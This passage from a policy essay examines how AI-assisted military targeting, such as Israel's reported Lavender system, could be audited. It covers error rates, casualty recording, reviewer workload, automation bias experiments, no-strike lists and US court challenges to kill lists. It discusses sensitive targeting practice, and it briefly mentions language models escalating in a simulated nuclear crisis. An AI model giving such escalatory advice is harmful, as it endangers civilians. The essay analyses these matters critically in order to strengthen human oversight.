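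Later work has added detail without settling the error rate. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain the scoring as positive-unlabeled learning. The software receives data on a few confirmed militants and a large population whose status is unknown, and it scores everyone by statistical similarity to the confirmed cases. An auditor cannot use this data to measure how many civilians the software wrongly flags, because it includes no confirmed civilians. She would have to establish the status of people in a separate sample. But Rehak credits journalists for what is known about the underlying data, so the interview does not independently confirm their reporting.

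In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA* presented testimony from 24 Israeli military and intelligence insiders, who described AI systems that identified large numbers of suspected low-ranking Hamas members, according to A News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026). The film supports the claim that the army used such systems on a large scale, but one of its directors, Yuval Abraham, also wrote the 2024 investigation, and A News mentions no second test of Lavender's accuracy. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The 10 percent error rate is best treated as an internal finding reported by several officers, because nobody has published the definition or evidence behind it.

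### Ground truth after a strike

The Lavender sample reportedly came before the army adopted the lists wholesale. Nominations are usually harder to judge after a strike, by finding out who died, than before it.

People killed in a strike cannot explain who they were, and the army that killed them may record them as fighters by default. According to TRT Haber, Ben Daniel's +972 essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) claims that Israeli records list everyone whom the software flagged and the army killed as a terrorist, so the system's errors disappear. The essay itself attributes to the army's deputy chief of staff the view that all of the roughly 70,000 dead in Gaza were "terrorists". That remark does not prove how staff recorded each death, and the essay is an opinion piece, but the practice would not be unique to Israel. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported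 that the Obama administration in effect counted military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent.

Under such a rule, the 26 percent in the worked example would become zero. If engineers then trained the software on the records, it would treat the wrongly killed civilians as examples of fighters and would probably flag more people like them.

Aircraft and satellites can show damage much better than they can show deaths. Ben Daniel notes that UN analysts used satellite images to count about 193,000 damaged or destroyed buildings in Gaza by July 2025, but an image of a collapsed roof does not show who was under it. Good video is often unavailable too. *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022) reports findings by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on the American-led air campaign against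 the Islamic State. The team that tracked civilian casualties received much less video of strikes that troops had called in as self-defence than of planned strikes. When a strike supported a partner force, the team had to rely on the Iraqi military's unreliable casualty assessments.

An audit of procedures can miss errors in a targeting system. In May 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that US Central Command had followed its procedures for strikes and casualty reporting. That December, the *New York Times* published a sharply critical review of 1,300 of the command's casualty reports, and in January 2022 RAND found that the Pentagon had failed to collect accurate data on civilian casualties. These findings are compatible because staff can follow reporting procedures correctly without having accurate information about who was killed.

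Nominations that never lead to a strike may go unchecked. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that when an attack fell through, staff immediately moved on because tens of thousands of other targets were waiting. If no one checks, a wrongly flagged man whom the army has not yet bombed stays on the list and is not counted in the error rate.

The people struck are also not a random selection from the list. The same sources said that the army did not bomb junior suspects in high-rise buildings because it did not want to use its more expensive precision bombs on them. An error rate based only on strikes would therefore leave out these suspects, and the software may not be equally accurate about them.

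An army can sometimes learn later whether a nomination was correct. Troops can search a nominated warehouse for rockets once they capture it, and captured membership lists can confirm or contradict a person's nomination. This evidence comes mostly from places the army reaches and groups that keep records. A better method would be to have separate analysts thoroughly investigate a random share of each week's nominations, using other sources, before anyone approves a strike. This would occupy skilled people when an army has few to spare, but it would include nominations the army would otherwise never check, and the analysts could clear people before they were killed.

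### When the database is wrong

Testing a model on images or records with known contents misses mistakes in the databases that it works with during operations.

Suppose the warehouse became a clinic two years ago. The image model correctly detects a large building with trucks outside, and other software correctly matches the location to a database entry labeled "rocket store". Every component has worked as designed, but the target nomination is wrong. Outdated data reportedly contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, although AI's role in the strike is unclear.

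Data about people can go out of date even faster. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that Palestinians changed phones constantly during the war, because they lost them or gave them to friends and wives. Suppose 2 percent of the correct links between phones and people become wrong each week and nobody updates them. After ten weeks, about 18 percent would be wrong, but a test of the model on its original data would give the same result as on the first day.

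To find such faults, an auditor has to test the data separately. She could draw a random sample of entries, note when someone last confirmed each one, and check it against a fresh source. She could then report how the share of wrong entries changes with time since confirmation, and the army could use this to decide how often to recheck its data. The IDF's assurance that its data are "regularly updated" would be more informative with such figures.

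Old assumptions can also persist inside a model. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* compares two strikes on civilian cars. In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after he had loaded water jugs into his car. In November 2023, an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters near the Lebanese border after the family had also loaded water. The article suggests that software trained to spot car bombs may have flagged both cars, but acknowledges that outsiders can't know how the targets were selected. The theory is speculative, but an auditor could easily test it by running footage of families loading water through the software and counting how often it nominates them as targets.

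A proposal in Just Security includes a similar test for the red cross, the red crescent and other protected emblems. Pentagon testers, including the operational test office, would fail any targeting software that recommended a strike where such an emblem was present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to certify that the system worked with the aid groups and civilian conditions in that region. A pass-or-fail test is more practical than an error rate because the tester doesn't need to know how many fighters live in the city. But it can find only the faults that testers thought to look for, and an opponent could exploit the rule by painting a red cross on a rocket truck.

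### Whether software is easier to audit than people

Despite these difficulties, AI-assisted targeting could be easier to audit than human judgement. An analyst who nominates a warehouse from experience may not be able to say exactly what persuaded her, and after a bad strike she has reasons to remember her decision favourably. An auditor cannot retest her fairly on the same file, because she already knows the outcome. With software, the auditor can rerun 10,000 old cases overnight, remove one phone contact from a man's record to see whether his score drops below the threshold, or compare this month's version with the last one.

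The Lavender sample partly supports this argument. The army reportedly had an error rate for the software within two weeks, because Lavender produced a list that staff could sample. No comparable figure seems to exist for the officers who used to build cases by hand. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He had a point that anger and grief can affect a soldier's judgment, but the officers also described pressure from above to find more targets, and lowering the threshold took a human decision.

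How well auditors can find errors depends on what the army records. A useful log would contain the data as they stood at the time, the model version, the score and the threshold, both for nominations that analysts approved and for those they rejected. It would also cover the human steps, which attestation alone does not record, such as which files the analyst opened, how long she spent on them and why she agreed. The army would have to protect the log against later changes, keep it for years, give auditors access to it and link each nomination to whatever it later learned about the person or building.

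A complete log of whom an army suspects and why would be extremely valuable to an opponent who stole it. Analysts who know their actions are recorded may also leave a file open for the expected number of minutes without reading it. Neither problem seems to justify keeping no log, since armies already protect secret archives and an auditor can compare the recorded time with each analyst's results.

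Logs would also allow a fair comparison between people and software. An army could take several hundred old cases for which it has since established the correct answer and give them to analysts working alone, to the software alone, and to analysts using the software. If analysts using the software made fewer mistakes than those working alone, that would give some support to the IDF's claim that such tools reduce errors. If they instead approved the software's mistakes, that would be evidence of automation bias. Without known correct answers, the army could use the logs to measure only how consistently each group behaved.

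### Routine audits after strikes

Most militaries look closely at a strike only after someone alleges that it went wrong. Waldman and Paradis propose automatic, independent audits for American strikes that bypass the normal targeting process. They were concerned about self-defence strikes, which troops can call in without the usual legal and intelligence checks. An Air Force officer told the *New York Times* that by late 2018 these made up about 80 percent of US air sorties against the Islamic State. One such strike killed dozens of civilians in Baghuz, Syria, in 2018 or soon after, as the campaign neared its end. Staff at the regional air operations centre watched in surprise on drone video.

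The rigour of each audit would depend on how much of the normal process the troops had skipped. Waldman and Paradis expect people to take more care when they know someone will check their work. They cite as precedent an Israeli Supreme Court ruling on targeted killings, which required a thorough and independent investigation after each attack, covering how precisely the forces had identified the target and the circumstances of the strike. Waldman and Paradis acknowledge that the court's decision to draw this requirement from human rights principles was controversial.

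Their trigger would miss many AI-assisted strikes, because a target nominated by software can pass through every formal step of the targeting process. An army could cover these strikes with random audits. Ben Daniel reports that the Israeli military said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or more than 400 a day. Nobody could investigate all of them thoroughly. A random sample of 384, or about 11 a day, would be enough to estimate a 10 percent error rate to within 3 percentage points, if investigators could establish the truth in each case.

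Auditors often could not determine whether a strike was correct. Suppose they resolved 284 of 384 cases and found 28 errors, or about 10 percent. The error rate for the whole sample would be 7 percent if all 100 unresolved strikes were correct and 33 percent if all were wrong. An honest audit would publish that range and the number of unresolved cases. An army counts unresolved cases as successes when it records the unidentified dead as fighters, and an audit should not do the same.

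Random audits would also deter carelessness less than automatic ones, since each strike in this example would have only a 1 in 39 chance of being audited. Combining the two would make sense, with automatic audits for strikes that skipped the normal process, strikes credibly reported to have killed civilians, and the first strikes after a major software update.

Auditors would also need to know which strikes involved software. Just Security has proposed that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms played a part in any incident of civilian harm, even if they only supported a decision. That would identify some failures, but to calculate an error rate, an auditor would still need the military's records of strikes that harmed no civilians and of target nominations it never acted on.

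## Speed and the human approval of targets

An audit of last month's target nominations cannot protect a building on tonight's list. Civilian systems handle this problem by delaying action. A court can order a stay, which suspends a decision while a judge examines it, and an agency can wait to collect a debt until the appeal is over, though Michigan's did not always do so.

Waiting does little harm in a dispute about money, but a strike often cannot wait. A launcher may fire and drive off within minutes, and soldiers under attack need help at once. Even the rocket warehouse could be empty in a week, with the rockets already fired at a town.

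International humanitarian law has something like a stay in the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. But only the people planning or carrying out the attack can apply it in time, and they have to rely on whatever information they have.

Review of a target therefore depends entirely on a person's approval within the targeting cycle. A claimant in Michigan could still appeal a bad fraud finding after an examiner signed it, but once an officer approves a bad target, the only remaining safeguard is usually a final check by the crew.

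### A thousand targets in 24 hours

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This illustrative number is only a little over twice the daily average that the Israeli military reported for its first 35 days of strikes in Gaza. Feldstein (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, calls the scope and scale of AI-enabled conflict in the Iran war unique.

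If a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each target, a list of 1,000 targets takes 500 hours to review. Finishing it in one day would require 21 people working 24 hours without a break, or 63 people each working an eight-hour shift. At 20 seconds per target, one person could finish the list in under six hours.

| Time per target | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 targets | People on eight-hour shifts | What a reviewer can do |
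|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | Read the label and glance at one image |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 | Check the dates of the evidence and compare the location with a list of protected sites |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 | Read the main reports, compare sources and question the casualty estimate |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 250 | Consult other analysts and perhaps obtain a new image |

One Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about twenty seconds on each person Lavender had marked. In that time, a reviewer checking a building can confirm that the file is labeled "rocket store" and that the picture shows a large building, but not who wrote the label or how old the picture is. The reviewer is therefore mostly checking that the software's output is consistent with itself.

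A reviewer who has 30 minutes to decide whether to approve a warehouse as a target can look for evidence against the nomination. She might notice that both reports of rockets came from the same informant, or that a recent image shows people queuing outside with children. But she still can't have a drone watch the warehouse for a day. If it became a clinic last year and everything in the file is older than that, reading the file carefully won't reveal the mistake.

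The 63 people are also a minimum. Reviewers need breaks and time to hand over to the next shift, so 12 files per shift is more realistic than 16. That requires 84 people, or 167 if two reviewers check each target independently. Nominations may also arrive in bursts, and clearing 200 within an hour would require 100 reviewers.

These are large numbers for a targeting staff, but a force that can strike 1,000 targets a day already employs far more people to fly, arm and repair its aircraft. Assigning only a handful of people to check the targets is partly a staffing decision. But money alone won't quickly supply more experienced analysts and military lawyers, because they take years to train.

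### Experiments on automation bias

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the software. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France, to decide whether aeroplanes belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

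Participants practised on five planes and then identified ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice, described as coming from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. They also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing.

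Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, which probably understates their willingness to defer. There were only two possible answers, so if the advice was right half the time, it agreed with the participant's first answer in about half the rounds and gave no reason to switch. When the advice disagreed, participants may have switched closer to 45 percent of the time.

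Knowing a little about AI made people more likely to follow it. The estimated probability that people would change their answer after AI advice was 20 percent among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent in the middle of the scale, and fell to 16 percent at the top. People were 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in harder rounds, and 1.7 points more likely when the algorithm was described as well tested. Those who had identified every practice plane correctly changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent of the time for those who had got them all wrong.

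These effects are fairly small, and a person who switches after good advice may be correcting a mistake, which is a proper use of the software. Among participants who did poorly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's advice. The share of their relevant switches that corrected an error rather than introduced one rose with AI background from about 50 to nearly 70 percent. This gives some support to training, although the researchers did not train anyone, and people who know about AI may differ in other ways.

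The study is weaker evidence about time pressure than its 7-second rounds suggest, because the harder rounds also hid more of the plane. The participants were ordinary adults, and no lives depended on their answers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little for such a simple task, but building a target file is more complex. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst who receives a nomination usually sees the software's answer first. An army could copy the experiment's order by having analysts record a judgement before they see the program's score.

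*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports a smaller pair of experiments that came closer to the decision to strike. Participants tried to tell enemies from civilians in briefly displayed images and decided whether a simulated drone should fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance. They were not trained targeting staff, but it is worrying that random advice made them so much less accurate.

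Language models may make the problem worse. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that these models present even wrong answers in fluent, confident prose, which makes a bad recommendation harder to recognise. They also argue that stress and time pressure add to people's biases. The argument is plausible, but it is inferred from research in other settings. They also describe a 2026 experiment in which three language models played out a nuclear crisis and none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. That experiment concerns the quality of the advice and does not show whether an officer would reject it.

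Too much distrust of the software can also kill people. Suppose the software correctly warns that a building is now a school, and the analyst dismisses the warning because she has seen false alarms all week. A useful test of human approval would therefore count both the bad recommendations reviewers accept and the good ones they reject.

### The September 2026 testimony

On September 16, 2026, five witnesses discussed military AI before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives that holds hearings but cannot pass laws. The hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance.

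Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the last of these, doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it caused harm. According to Military Times, she said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International said faster operations make it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

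Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, argued that policymakers should consider not only a system's autonomy but also whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. He pointed out that a small change in the input to a statistical system can produce a very different output.

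Chapa's view fits decision-support software well. A ship's defensive gun that automatically fires at anything approaching at missile speed is highly autonomous, but it follows fairly simple rules, and engineers can test it against most of what it will encounter at sea. A program that suggests which warehouse to bomb leaves the decision to a person, yet its errors can be much harder to predict. Rules based only on autonomy would cover the gun and leave out the program, even if an officer approved a suggestion every 20 seconds. Some lawmakers seem to have noticed this gap. The House version of the annual defence bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

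Autonomy still matters, because removing the last person from the decision also removes the chance that someone will notice something wrong. The commission opened its hearing with a case in which someone did. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, the American squad leader Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire, and the men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

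Ellison had very little time, so his case suggests that good judgement does not always take 30 minutes. But he could see the man's face, and he had the authority to stop the shooting. An officer who sees only "armed male, 94 percent" has less information, and another minute with the same label would not help her much.

Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned against blaming AI for every problem. He said it can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, and that it works within whatever level of civilian harm commanders have decided to accept. Mysyshyn similarly said that AI would not correct a rule that wrongly treats demographic traits as proof that someone is a lawful target. A reviewer who checks only whether each name fits the rule would not correct it either, so someone has to question the rule itself before the first target is nominated.

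### Who sets the pace

Missile defence offers the strongest support for the claim that speed rules out review. A crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, and if they hesitate, the people they are protecting can die. No one can read a file in that time, so people have to decide beforehand what the system may shoot at, where, and in which operating mode.

Those earlier decisions can go badly wrong. In 2003, Patriot air defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures, including errors in telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crews had too little time for a thorough review, but their commanders could have reviewed the practice of defaulting to those settings months earlier.

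Success in missile defence is also a weak argument for fast approvals elsewhere. A ballistic missile has a distinctive speed and course, while a city is full of vehicles and buildings that look alike. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the American AI policy group ARI accepts that AI has military value, but for this reason objects to extending autonomous targeting from narrowly limited air defence to ground and urban operations without closer policy attention.

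Staff can study a deliberate target, such as an airfield, a bridge or a naval base, for days or years before anyone orders a strike. The attacker often chooses the opening date too. The United States and Israel opened their campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. The naval installation beside the school in Minab had been there for many years, although planners reportedly compressed their work before the strike. Enemy action does not explain a lack of time to check a fixed site on the first day of a campaign the attacker started.

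Tempo is therefore partly up to commanders, and the Pentagon has openly chosen speed. Its 2023 AI strategy lists "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its aims, according to Military Times. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. There are good military reasons for speed. Striking many air defence sites at once can protect the attacker's pilots, and a slower campaign gives the enemy time to scatter its launchers among houses. A longer war may also kill more civilians than a short one.

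David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, doubts that targeting methods designed for counter-insurgency would be useful against an opponent like China, because of the pace and scale of the fighting. The Pentagon claims that its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm is "scalable" to such a war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Deptula is probably right about mobile launchers, which nobody could watch for days in the middle of a large war. But his argument is much weaker for the many fixed sites such a war would involve, because staff can check those in peacetime, when they have the most time.

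Other critics think human approval cannot be made to work. In Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), rights groups and individuals call on companies and states to stop supplying AI for military kill chains. CounterVortex's *Rights groups call to end AI in warfare* reports that more than 200 signed it, and that they believe keeping a "human in the loop" cannot prevent the lethal consequences of AI-accelerated targeting. They have good grounds for saying this about a 20-second approval, but the claim goes too far for deliberate targets, because an army could provide the 63 people or strike fewer targets.

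Küsters and Conradie mostly blame the institutions around the software. In their view, militaries satisfy the formal requirement for a human decision, but their incentives and political resistance to accountability make genuine control unlikely. If they are right, telling officers to be more careful will achieve little while their superiors keep asking for more targets.

### Moving the checks earlier

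An army can do much of the review before a target reaches the approval queue. Suppose it keeps 5,000 fixed targets on file and rechecks each one every 90 days. That is about 56 files a day, or 28 hours of work at 30 minutes each, which four people on eight-hour shifts can do. If 1,000 of those targets then come up for attack in one day, spending five more minutes on each to look for anything that has changed takes 11 people.

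As in an audit, the analyst who rechecks the warehouse should be independent and use fresh sources. She can also look for evidence that it is not a rocket store, such as regular deliveries of medicine. For targets that appear without warning, commanders can validate categories and conditions in advance. They might decide that a launcher seen firing in open country needs one confirmation, while a covered truck in a town needs two confirmations and a lawyer's review.

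Expiry dates would stop old evidence from looking current. Each fact in a file would carry the date when someone last confirmed it, and the software would block approval once a fact was too old. A bunker's location might stay valid for a year and a warehouse's contents for two weeks, while a link between a phone and a person might last a day. Staff would need new evidence to renew a date, because rechecking an old photograph doesn't show whether the fact is still true.

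The site in Minab shows why the date of a target file matters. According to Military Times, Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the school was inside the naval compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the strike, the school had its own website. A file last confirmed in 2012 would have been accurate then, but not when the strike took place. Change detection, one of the uses that Feldstein defended, might have flagged the new wall, though someone would still have had to find out what was behind it.

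No-strike lists work well at high speed, because a computer can compare 1,000 locations with a list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites almost instantly. A match should block the nomination until a senior officer has reviewed it, since a protected building can lose its protection if fighters use it for attacks. The lists miss new sites, such as recently opened clinics, so they depend on aid groups and residents to supply current locations.

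A no-strike list has to reach the people who release the weapon. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without the usual briefing and did not have that information. Software could prevent this failure by blocking a target until it has checked the current list.

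A cap on approvals would protect the time reviewers have for each target. If each reviewer may approve no more than 12 deliberate targets per shift, a commander with 20 reviewers on duty over the day can get at most 240 of 1,000 targets approved. For the other 760, the commander can find more reviewers, drop the less valuable targets or wait, but can't get them approved by asking the same 20 people to read faster. Urgent attacks in defence of troops would need an exception, and an army could limit its abuse by recording and auditing every use.

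A cap doesn't ensure that reviewers think about each nomination. Airport security agencies test whether screeners are paying attention by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray feed. An army could test reviewers in the same way with false nominations, locked so that no aircraft could receive them. A reviewer who rejected only three in ten of these would offer little protection against mistaken targets, however long she spent on each file. The tests would also provide evidence about automation bias in trained staff doing their real job, which experiments with the public cannot.

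Commanders also need written rules for pausing before the operation starts. They might pause when reviewers miss too many false nominations, when two strikes hit the wrong building in a week, or when a large number of people flee into the area. Losing a data source should also trigger a pause, because the software may keep producing high confidence scores without it. Mysyshyn told the commission that testers should check whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure. An exercise could also show whether a junior officer would pause the system while a general was waiting for targets.

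Stopping everything during an enemy attack could be dangerous, so a pause should apply only to the part that has failed, such as nominations of warehouses in one city, while missile defence and manual targeting continue. An officer with no responsibility for the number of strikes should decide when to resume, because a commander who is short of targets has a reason to call the problem solved.

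## Appeals before a strike

A reviewer with two hours and fresh images still can't ask the person in the file whether it is accurate. In civilian systems, an appeal gives that person a chance to dispute it. The agency tells her what it has decided and why, she responds at a hearing, and someone with the power to reverse the decision rules on it. If one of these steps is missing, the others protect her much less. Michigan held hearings, but people who never saw a notice didn't know to request a hearing.

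Notice is the hardest part of a civilian appeals process to carry over to targeting. A rocket commander who learns that an army plans to kill him will move house, throw away his phone and look for the informant. If the army also gives its reasons, he may learn which phone and which informant exposed him. International humanitarian law gives fighters no right to notice or reasons. But the army may be wrong about who is a fighter, and it can't notify only the people it has listed by mistake, because it doesn't know who they are.

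### Who could appeal

An appeal is conceivable only for people whom an army nominates by name. The United States has kept a list of such people for counterterrorism. The procedure for adding names comes from presidential guidance issued in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion*. An agency nominated someone, and the heads of the national security agencies considered the case. If they all agreed, the nominating agency could approve lethal action against a foreigner after telling the president. The president decided cases involving Americans. Officials did this over a series of meetings in Washington, so they could at least have considered an objection.

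An army that strikes a launcher crew or the guards at a warehouse usually doesn't know their names. The same is true of signature strikes, in which it attacks unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern. The army can't notify people it hasn't identified, and in dynamic targeting it has no time to hear an appeal. These people depend on what the army does beforehand, such as keeping a no-strike list. An aid group can put a clinic on that list, but a man can't register himself as a civilian, because a fighter could do so too.

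Targeting software can name more people than any appeal system could handle. One officer told +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. At an hour each, their appeals would occupy about 21 judges for a year, and the files would be out of date long before the judges finished. A nomination may also start from a phone whose user nobody has identified. Two journalists later alleged in a court complaint that the 2013 guidance allowed officials to designate people based on metadata alone.

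### *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*

Anwar al-Aulaqi, a Muslim cleric born in New Mexico, had American and Yemeni citizenship and was hiding in Yemen. In July 2010 the U.S. Treasury publicly designated him a terrorist, alleging that he had instructed the man accused of trying to bomb an airliner bound for Detroit. Newspapers, citing unnamed officials, reported that the CIA and a military command had authority to kill him. His father, Nasser, sued that August. According to *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Nasser did not deny his son's ties to al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch. He asked the court to bar the government from killing his son unless his son posed a "concrete, specific, and imminent threat" that no lesser means could stop, and to order it to disclose its criteria for killing citizens.

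Judge John Bates dismissed the case in December 2010, partly for lack of standing, the right to bring a particular case. A relative can sue as someone's "next friend" only if that person can't reach the courts himself and the relative is acting in his interests, as he would see them. Bates found that neither condition was met. The son could surrender peacefully, and the government had said that the law would then bar it from using lethal force. He might also have been able to talk to lawyers online from hiding. His published articles rejected Western law, which suggested that he did not want to sue.

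Bates also relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some decisions to the president and Congress. To rule for the father, he would have had to decide how deeply the son was involved with al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, whether the American war against al-Qaeda extended to that branch, how imminent the threat was and whether anything short of killing would stop it. He found no legal standards for answering these questions. The father had conceded that judges couldn't review an imminent threat in real time, and proposed that they enforce the order afterwards, through contempt proceedings or damages. The government had also invoked the state secrets privilege, but Bates did not rule on that argument.

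Judge Bates called his conclusion "somewhat unsettling". Earlier in the opinion he asked how the government could need a judge's approval to monitor an American abroad electronically but not to kill him. He denied that he was giving the president unreviewable authority to kill any American he labels an enemy. Opinio Juris' *The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates' Al-Aulaqi Decision* (2010), a post on an international law blog, argues that he did give the president that authority, because officials need only keep quiet about whom they have listed to avoid review. A reader replied that the judge's remarks about surrender concerned only who could sue. If so, the ruling may be harsher than the post suggests, since the political question ground could have defeated a suit by the son himself.

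A fighter who knows he is a target can avoid a strike by surrendering. A person on the list by mistake may not know he needs to surrender, and if he finds out, he has to hand himself over to a government that thinks he is a terrorist. Al-Aulaqi never surrendered, and an American drone killed him on September 30, 2011.

### *Zaidan v. Trump*, later *Kareem v. Haspel*

The two journalists who sued in March 2017 denied any part in terrorism and said they were on the list by mistake, which made their case much more like an ordinary appeal. Ahmad Zaidan, a Syrian and Pakistani citizen, had worked for Al Jazeera for over 20 years and had interviewed Osama bin Laden before the September 11 attacks. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American, reported from rebel-held Syria.

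The complaint in *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al* (2017) alleged that the government had put the plaintiffs' travel, communications, contacts and social media content into algorithms. Zaidan relied on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. According to Lawfare's *Judicial Review of Decisions to Kill American Citizens Under the AUMF*, those documents led to press reports in 2015 that a program for analysing metadata had picked him out. Metadata show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The program, SKYNET, looked for patterns typical of terrorists. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda travels to the same places as its couriers and calls some of the same people, so his records can look a lot like theirs.

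Kareem had no such document. He had survived five explosions between June and August 2016. Two strikes hit his office, one hit a place he had just left, one destroyed a vehicle he had just been in, and the last blast was a few yards from his car.

In *Zaidan v. Trump*, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed Zaidan's claims in June 2018 for lack of standing. She accepted for the purposes of the motion that his name was on the SKYNET list. But he had not identified anyone on that list whom the United States had then targeted, so she found his claim that he was also on the kill list speculative. This is a serious obstacle for anyone whom targeting software flags by mistake, because even if a leak revealed the software's output, the person would still have to connect it to a decision that officials made in secret.

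Collyer let three of Kareem's six claims continue. She held that the other three, which asked whether officials had acted reasonably and within their legal authority, raised political questions. The 2013 guidance set out who had to meet and approve, but contained no test that a judge could apply to the person listed. The claims she allowed rested on constitutional rights, including the right to a hearing before the government takes a life. Al-Aulaqi's father had asked a court to limit when the government could strike, whereas Kareem wanted officials to consider his evidence before they decided. Reprieve, which campaigns against such strikes, reports in its *Stop Unlawful Drone Strikes Update* that Collyer asked at the hearing whether the government really thought that a citizen in a war zone had "no constitutional right to notice".

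Courthouse News reported the journalists' complaint that America had no administrative procedure for challenging a place on the list. The closest thing to one came up in settlement talks, when the government agreed to read a written submission from Kareem in case it had targeted him or was considering it. He declined and asked to see the government's information so that he could rebut it, which is understandable because he had never seen the accusation he would be answering. The offer may still have been worth taking, because he could have explained his profession and his reasons for meeting militants to anyone who held a file on him, though the submission might also have helped them find him.

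### The state secrets privilege

In January 2019 the government invoked the state secrets privilege against Kareem's remaining claims. The head of the responsible department has to consider the matter personally and claim the privilege formally. A judge then decides whether disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security. If it would, the judge can't order disclosure, however much the other side needs the evidence. The judge then decides whether the case can go on without the secret material.

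Collyer (2019), in *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al*, dismissed the case because confirming that Kareem was a target would let him evade attack and might expose how the government had watched him, and he couldn't prove his claim without that information. Kareem had suggested using the procedures that protect classified evidence in criminal courts. Collyer replied that a prosecutor who wants to keep such evidence secret can drop the charges, but the government, as the defendant in Kareem's suit, had no charges to drop. An American who suspects that his government is trying to kill him with a drone therefore wouldn't see the evidence material to his case, though he would see the evidence material to his defence, in some form, if he were on trial for his life.

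The modern state secrets privilege comes from a 1953 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Reynolds*, about the crash of a B-29 bomber. Three widows wanted the accident report, and the Air Force refused because the plane had been testing secret equipment. The Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little or nothing about the equipment. Collyer did read classified statements from the acting defense secretary and the director of national intelligence, but under *Reynolds* she did not have to examine the underlying evidence.

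The federal appeals court in Washington vacated her state secrets ruling and ordered the case dismissed for lack of standing. Henderson (2021), writing for a three-judge panel in *Kareem v. Haspel*, held that Kareem had not plausibly alleged that any of the five strikes was American and aimed at him. Syria and Russia were bombing the same areas, other people had been with him or nearby each time, and his lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain the missile that hit the vehicle was an American type. The court took no position on state secrets or political questions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case and gave no reason, according to Reprieve.

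Henderson was probably right that a Syrian or Russian attack was the more likely explanation on the evidence Kareem had. But Kareem had no way to get better evidence. As his lawyers pointed out, a person can hardly identify who is firing a missile at him. To get a hearing, he first had to show that he was on a list whose contents the government would neither confirm nor deny.

### Secret evidence on lists that can be corrected

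Governments also use secret evidence to put people on asset-freeze and no-fly lists. Those people rarely see the whole case against them either, but some have got their names removed.

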